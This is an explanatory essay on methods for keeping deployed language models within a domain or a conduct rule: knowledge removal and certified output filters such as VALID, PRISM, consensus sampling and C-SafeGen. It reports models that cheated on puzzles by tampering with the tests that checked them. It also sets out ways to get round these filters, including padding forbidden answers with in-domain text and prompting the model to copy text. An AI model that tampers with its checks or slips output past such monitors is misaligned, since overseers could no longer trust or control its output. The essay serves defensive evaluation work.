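### Limits on knowledge and limits on conduct

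Switching off a module is a strong defence when a user wants knowledge that the assistant doesn't need. A hospital's public assistant, for example, can help patients without knowing how to alter a virus. Role-play, false claims of authority and repeated attempts can make a model more willing to answer, but they can only draw out knowledge that the core has learned.

In a discussion published with a forum post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, one question is whether removing knowledge still helps if the model can work it out or the user can supply it in the prompt. The reply is that it does, because the user might have to paste in millions of tokens of virology, and the developer could monitor the prompt and intervene before the model answered.

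That reply is reasonable for virology but much weaker for doses. Suppose the hospital put its dosing knowledge in a module and switched it off for the public. A patient could type in two lines from a medicine's leaflet and ask how many tablets to take. To answer, the model would need only reading comprehension and some arithmetic, which it learned from general text.

The hospital would also struggle to decide what to put in the module. Texts that explain how paracetamol works, why too much of it damages the liver and why kidney function matters often mention doses as well. If the hospital trained the module on all these texts, switching it off would remove the explanations along with the doses. Labelling only the sentences that contain a dose might separate doses from explanations better, but the module might then absorb related knowledge from unlabelled text. Anthropic acknowledges that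 some knowledge may be too entangled for any method to separate cleanly.

Even a clean separation could make the assistant more dangerous. The story model without its alien module wrote about robots instead, and a medical model without dosing knowledge might likewise make up a plausible dose. MedGemma similarly invented a warfarin dose for a baby. An invented dose would break the hospital's rule just as a correct one would, and it could also poison the patient. The hospital would still need either to train the assistant to decline or to check its answers for doses.

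Many other conduct limits have the same problem. A maths tutor must not reveal the solution, but it has to know the solution to judge whether a pupil is on the right track. A mental-health chatbot that promises a suicidal person that everything will be fine isn't using specialist knowledge, so there is no module to switch off.

However, gradient routing can isolate some kinds of behavior. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it on models that learned to cheat on number puzzles by tampering with the test that checked their answers. When a monitor caught the cheating, training on that attempt updated only a removable adapter. Deleting the adapter after training reduced cheating to nearly zero, including kinds that the monitor could not detect. But the models picked up most of that cheating during training that the researchers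 controlled, whereas a medical model learns to state doses long before a hospital starts to use it, from the same texts that teach it about medicines.

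## VALID and PRISM: a mathematical bound on out-of-domain answers

Tests of GRAM can estimate how much knowledge stays in the core, but they can't show that no prompt will elicit it. The same is true of every method so far, because each was tested on a sample of prompts. Emde and colleagues designed VALID, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, to provide a certificate, meaning a proven upper bound, for every possible prompt, on the probability of an answer.

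The proof is short, and it holds against attacks nobody has invented yet. However, it bounds the probability of each forbidden answer separately. A deployer would rather know the probability that a user gets any forbidden answer, which can be far higher. A tighter bound also makes the system refuse more permitted questions. PRISM, a later version, reduces these refusals, but its best-scoring variant relies on a classifier, which makes the bound less meaningful.

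### A guide that never reads the prompt

In VALID, a large model, L, writes the answers, and a small guide model, G, estimates how probable each answer would be as in-domain text. In the medical version, L is Llama 3 8B. The researchers trained G from scratch on about 200,000 questions and answers from PubMedQA, a biomedical research collection, and then on L's answers to such questions. With 184 million weights, G is too small to answer medical questions well, but it only has to recognise medical text.

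VALID handles a prompt x in four steps:

1. L writes a complete answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. Software calculates L(y|x), the probability that L gives this answer to this prompt, and G(y), the probability that G gives the same text without any prompt.
3. If the two probabilities are close enough, the user receives the answer.
4. If not, L tries again, up to T attempts in total. If every attempt fails, the system declines.

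The test in step 3 is

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \leq kN$$

where k is a threshold set by the deployer. With k = 2, L may give each token up to 2² = 4 times the probability that G gives it, on average. The limit grows with N because the gap between the models adds up over the tokens, so a fixed limit would reject long answers of every kind.

G does not take the prompt as input, because the prompt may come from an attacker. G(y) is therefore the same for a given answer y, whatever the user writes.

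### Why the bound holds for every prompt

Take any answer y and any prompt x, and consider a single attempt. If y fails the test, the user cannot receive it, so its probability is zero. If y passes, the test can be rearranged to give

$$L(y \mid x) \leq 2^{kN} \, G(y)$$

L(y|x) is also the probability that L proposes y in that attempt. In both cases, then, the user receives y with a probability of at most 2<sup>kN</sup>G(y). There are at most T attempts, so the probability for the whole system, M, is at most T times as large:

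$$M(y \mid x) \leq 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so no wording can raise the limit.

An attacker can therefore get an out-of-domain answer through only if L was unlikely to write it. Emde and colleagues give the example of the sentence "The cow drinks milk". If the user tells the model to repeat it, L becomes almost certain to write it, so the ratio rises sharply and the software rejects it. The sentence may pass if the user asks a vague question about animals, but L will rarely write it in reply.

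The proof assumes that the software draws answers from the same probabilities it uses in the test. Many services make a model more predictable by lowering a setting called the temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so it always proposes the same answer. If the software then ran the test with probabilities for a temperature of 1, the bound would not hold. The deployer also needs access to L's probabilities, which a closed service may not provide.

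### Two answers of 20 tokens

Suppose L writes two 20-token answers, one about medicine and one about tax. The table uses the paper's illustrative probabilities, with k = 2 and a single attempt.

| | Medical answer | Tax answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each token under L | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of each token under G | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Ratio for each token | 2 | 10 |
| Log ratio for the whole answer | 20 | 66.4 |
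| Limit, kN | 40 | 40 |
| Result | Passes | Rejected |
| Bound for every prompt | (4 × 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴ | (4 × 0.01)²⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁸ |

A different prompt could get the tax answer through only if L gave the answer's tokens an average probability of 0.04 or less. L would then write that exact answer at most about once in 10²⁸ attempts.

The permitted medical answer also has a very low bound. Any exact sequence of 20 tokens is improbable when many wordings are possible, so a low bound doesn't by itself show a strong restriction. The bound matters most for the worst possible prompt. Without VALID, an instruction to repeat the tax answer could raise its probability from 10⁻²⁰ to nearly 1.

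### Adding up the forbidden answers

Emde and colleagues call the bound on a single answer an atomic certificate. A domain certificate at level ε means that no forbidden answer has a probability above ε. To limit the total probability of forbidden answers, they would need to add up the bounds on all of them. They consider this intractable because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe the forbidden set precisely.

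For an example service that handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year from a given list, the paper recommends an ε of about 10⁻⁹. The service receives about 315 million requests a year, so with that ε any single answer on the list would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average.

But users who want tax advice don't care about its exact wording. Suppose the advice has ten places where any of four words would do. That gives 4¹⁰, or about 1.05 million, versions of the same answer. If each can have a probability of 10⁻⁹, together they can reach

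$$1.05 \times 10^{6} \times 10^{-9} \approx 0.001$$

The certificate would then allow about 330,000 violations a year (900 a day) instead of one. With 15 such places there would be over a billion versions, and the bounds would add up to more than 1, so the certificate would rule out nothing. These are worst cases, in which every request is an attack and every version reaches its limit. Actual rates could be much lower, but the certificate does not guarantee that.

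To limit a million versions to one violation a year in total, the deployer would need an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, and that would still cover only one piece of advice.

The proof can in principle limit the total. For all forbidden answers of length N, a set F, adding up the bounds gives

$$M(F \mid x) \leq 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(F)$$

where G(F) is the total probability that the guide gives to the set. With k = 2, 20 tokens and one attempt, the first factor is about 10¹². One violation a year would therefore require G(F) to be below about 3 × 10⁻²¹, far too small to measure by sampling from G.

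The same difficulty arises in the paper that inspired VALID, *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which compares a model with a "safe" one that never trained on a given copyrighted work. As *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) explains, this kind of guarantee covers a whole set of outputs, such as everything substantially similar to the work, but it prevents copying only if the safe model gives that set a negligible total probability.

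VALID's published certificates also cover only a finite list of forbidden answers. Software that blocked only exact matches to those answers would achieve an ε of zero on the list with no false refusals, but it would stop nothing else. The ε for a list is therefore useful mainly as evidence about answers not on the list.

### What a tighter bound costs

For the medical test, the researchers drew the forbidden list from SQuAD, a general question-answering dataset, leaving out its medical categories. They also removed ambiguous answers, such as "10 million people every year", which could refer to people with a disease or tourists in a city. They focused on answers of at least 10 tokens.

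Used only as a detector, VALID rejected 99% of the out-of-domain answers and 1% of the medical ones at k = 5.35. This is a loose threshold, since it allows L to assign each token about 41 times the probability that G does. A domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ required a lower k, which raised the false refusal rate to 15%.

The typical out-of-domain answer has a much lower bound than the certificate's ε. With k set to refuse 10% of medical answers, 95% of the out-of-domain answers had individual bounds below 10⁻¹⁰. But ε depends on the least protected answer on the list, which is probably a short one, since G's probability for a text shrinks with every token.

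The researchers then measured how many PubMedQA questions the certified system could still handle.

| Domain certificate | PubMedQA score | Share of L's correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | – |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% | 9% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% | 35% |

A question counted toward these scores only if L chose correctly between "yes", "no" and "maybe" and VALID accepted the written answer already in the collection. The scores therefore don't measure how good the certified system's own written answers would be.

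Allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the false refusal rate at most thresholds. It also makes the bound five times looser, which is minor on a scale of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰. If every permitted question had the same 15% chance of rejection at each attempt, five attempts would cut refusals to less than 1 in 10,000. The actual improvement was much smaller, which suggests that VALID rejects nearly every answer to some questions, so patients who ask them would rarely get a reply however often the model tried.

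The results were much worse on medical questions from MMLU, the general knowledge test that supplied OffTopicEval's forbidden questions. The score was 14.1% with a certificate of 10⁻¹⁰, and only 37.1% at ε = 1, where the certificate guarantees nothing. The guide had learned the style of PubMedQA and treated many answers in another style as out-of-domain. Emde and colleagues expect that training the guide on questions like MMLU's would help. A hospital would face the same problem, since its patients do not write like biomedical researchers.

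Some false refusals may be unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that for some policies, if a model can produce any text, every guard that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. The result sets no minimum for the average error, so a guard can still be accurate in ordinary use. Exact guards are still possible where software can observe and intercept every action, which is how Utah's drug list is meant to work for prescriptions.

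### An answer without its question

Because G does not take the prompt as input, it can approve an answer that makes sense only for a different question. In the paper's example, a tax chatbot answers "Once a year" when a user asks how often a tax report is due. G would also approve that answer if the user asked how often to shower, although the question is out-of-domain and the answer is terrible advice. Emde and colleagues suggest training L to repeat the subject in its answers. G would then be less likely to approve the shower answer, because it would mention showers.

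G also captures little of a text's meaning. It may not be able to distinguish a medical statement from its opposite, and the researchers accept that VALID can keep a model from discussing other subjects but probably can't make it behave well within its own. VALID would not enforce the hospital's conduct limit on doses, because a dose is ordinary medical text.

Another weakness comes from averaging over the whole answer. Suppose L puts the 20-token tax answer after some medical text. Each medical token adds 1 to the log ratio but 2 to the limit, so it creates room for the tax tokens. If the probabilities per token stay the same, 27 medical tokens are enough:

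$$27 \times 1 + 66.4 = 93.4 \leq 2 \times 47 = 94$$

Each exact version of this longer answer is still extremely rare, so the certificate holds. But if a prompt leads L to write one version or another almost every time, the user will almost always get the tax advice.

The paper discusses a related attack, in which the user gets L to copy text to which G might assign high probability. It argues that the attacker cannot see G's scores, and that G is very unlikely to assign high probability to coherent text on a subject absent from its training data. Both points make the attack harder to design, but neither is part of the proof. Emde and colleagues did not test VALID against adversarial prompts, so its violation rate under attack is unknown.

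### PRISM: a guide with general knowledge

*Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, EACL, March 2026) presents PRISM, a method intended to make up for the guide model's limited knowledge. PRISM's guide is Llama 3.2 1B, which has already been trained on a very wide range of text.

Such a model can't serve as a guide unchanged, because it assigns similar probabilities to text about tax and text about medicine. In one test, it rejected only 8.7% of non-medical answers. The researchers therefore trained it further on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 non-medical ones. They argue that non-medical answers are easy to collect because almost any general chat log contains many of them.

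They compared four ways of training the guide. The simplest, PRISM-GA, minimises

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{medical}}\left[\log G(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}\left[\log G(y)\right]$$

where each 𝔼 is an average over one set of answers. The loss falls when medical answers become more probable and when other answers become less so. PRISM-NPO and PRISM-DPO pursue similar aims but discourage the guide from moving far from its starting point. PRISM-BC turns the guide into a classifier, which gives the whole answer a single score for how medical it looks.

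The table shows the results as percentages. The first two columns use answers written by L, and the last two give the certified PubMedQA score.

| Guide | Medical answers wrongly refused | Other answers rejected | Score at 10⁻⁵ | Score at 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | 9.4 | 90.5 | 31.8 | 0.4 |
| PRISM-GA | 3.1 | 97.6 | 65.5 | 45.1 |
| PRISM-NPO | 3.3 | 92.3 | 32.3 | 14.3 |
| PRISM-DPO | 5.8 | 95.0 | 28.5 | 13.2 |
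| PRISM-BC | 8.6 | 98.5 | 72.4 | 72.4 |

Without any certificate, the model scored 72.5%, so PRISM-BC appears to provide a very tight bound almost for free.

VALID's scores here are far below the 66.7% and 47.7% that its inventors reported, although Zhang and colleagues used the guide that the inventors released. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it may come from a different list of forbidden answers, since one poorly protected answer can force the deployer to lower k for all of them. PRISM-GA's scores are slightly below VALID's original ones, so its advantage on this benchmark depends on which VALID figures a deployer believes.

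The evidence for PRISM is stronger on real conversations. The researchers used 1,000 non-medical chats from a public collection that was not part of the training data. VALID achieved a bound below 1 on these chats only by refusing more than half of the permitted medical answers. PRISM-GA and PRISM-BC did so with false refusal rates below 20%, and PRISM-BC was the only guide to do so with a rate below 5%.

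PRISM was also better at rejecting disguised questions. Llama wrote 100 maths problems set in medical stories, much like the disguised questions in OffTopicEval. VALID rejected 86% of them but also refused 17% of genuine medical answers. PRISM-GA and PRISM-BC rejected all 100 with few or no false refusals. Some of the problems were dose calculations, which a hospital might want its nurses' assistant to answer, so the deployer would still have to decide whether to count them as in-domain.

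False medical claims were harder to catch. The researchers reversed the correct PubMedQA answers and had Llama write convincing explanations for the reversed answers. PRISM-BC did best, with an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.72 for the untrained Llama guide and 0.64 for VALID, but a hospital could not rely on any of the three to keep wrong advice from patients.

### Whether the proof survives a classifier

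PRISM-GA's guide is still a language model, so VALID's proof applies to it unchanged. PRISM-BC's guide is a classifier, and its raw output, written G(y) in the paper, is a score that is not a probability and can be negative. A negative number has no logarithm, so the software must first convert the score into a positive number. Zhang and colleagues do not define that conversion.

Once the score is positive, the bound on each answer survives. Call the score c(y). An answer passes only if L(y|x) is at most 2<sup>kN</sup>c(y), and the rest of the derivation follows as before:

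$$M(y \mid x) \leq 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot c(y)$$

The proof never uses the fact that G(y) is a probability. It requires only a positive number that does not depend on the prompt.

Unlike a language model's probabilities, a classifier's scores have no limit on their total. A language model's probabilities for all possible answers add up to at most 1, so if it makes some answers more probable, it must make others less so. A classifier can give high scores to a billion forbidden answers at once.

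An ordinary filter that reads only the answer provides an even stronger version of the same guarantee. If it blocks a particular text, the probability of that text is zero for every prompt. This does not show that the filter blocks all forbidden text, because it may misclassify the next answer. Similarly, PRISM-BC's tight certificate shows that the classifier gave low scores to the answers on the list. Its value for other answers, like ExpGuard's, depends on how well the classifier performs in tests.

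The size of PRISM-GA's bounds can also mislead. On the researchers' test answers, they were typically about 15,000 orders of magnitude below L's probabilities, compared with about 155 for VALID. The training loss keeps falling without limit as the guide makes non-medical text less probable. Both reductions are far greater than any service would need for a single answer, and neither limits the total probability of out-of-domain answers.

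### Bounds on the total risk

Two other methods do limit the combined probability of all unsafe answers, but with different assumptions. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use several large models instead of a small guide. In each round, the software draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and asks how probable every model finds it. It accepts the answer with probability

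$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities}}{\text{average of all the probabilities}}$$

where s is the number of models that the deployer hopes are safe. An answer that only one model would write is therefore very unlikely to pass. If no answer passes in R rounds, the system declines. For any prompt and any set of unsafe answers, the total risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

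For example, if the two safest of three models give an unsafe answer to a prompt once in 10,000 times on average, a system with R = 5 gives one at most 5 times in 10,000. If an adversarial prompt raises that average to 50%, the bound is 250%, so it guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks work on many models at once, and consider the method more useful against a fault hidden in one model. The method also often declines to answer if the safe models rarely agree on wording.

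*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, posted in October 2026) takes a statistical approach. It uses a guardrail model that scores each answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). The answering model writes one claim at a time, roughly a sentence, and the guardrail checks the text so far. If the guardrail rates the text unsafe, the software deletes the latest claim and the answering model tries again. If the answering model keeps failing, the software disturbs that model's stored internal activity to produce more varied attempts.

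The deployer then runs the system on a sample of calibration prompts and calculates an upper limit on its average score. The theorem is worded as if it limited the risk of each answer, but the inequalities in its proof limit only the average. Suppose all n calibration answers score zero. With 95% confidence, one of the paper's two formulas limits the true average to

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 1,000 prompts, this limit is about 0.3%. It covers all unsafe wordings together, which VALID's certificate does not. But to lower it to 10⁻⁹, the deployer would need to test about 3 billion prompts without a failure.

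The table compares what each method limits.

| Method | What the bound limits | Prompts covered | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID and PRISM | Each answer separately | All | The guide gives forbidden answers very low scores |
| Consensus sampling | All unsafe answers together | All, but the limit rises with the models' own risk | Enough of the models are safe on that prompt |
| C-SafeGen | The average score from a guardrail model | Those that resemble the calibration sample | The guardrail judges correctly |

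C-SafeGen provides no certificate in VALID's sense, because a new kind of attack can make future prompts unlike the calibration sample. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave certification that adapts to new prompts for future work. However, an abstract of *C-SafeGen* on the NeurIPS website describes a version for prompts that arrive one after another.

According to another theorem, checking claims one by one without the disturbed attempts gives the same mix of answers as generating whole answers and discarding the unsafe ones. The theorem assumes that an answer is unsafe if any opening part of it is unsafe. This assumption can fail for good medical advice. If an answer reports a dangerous rumour about a medicine and then corrects it, the guardrail may delete the rumour before the model reaches the correction.

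The researchers tested the system on two sets of harmful requests, using attack text optimised against the answering model. Every setting certified for an average risk of 10% stayed below that level. The attacks did not target the guardrail or adapt to the deletions, so a user who studied the whole system might succeed more often.

A general guardrail like ExpGuard would probably not enforce the hospital's dose rule, so the certified risk could be close to zero even for an assistant that names a dose in every answer. Even with a guardrail trained on that rule, the hospital would need a calibration sample that includes patients who try to get around the rule.
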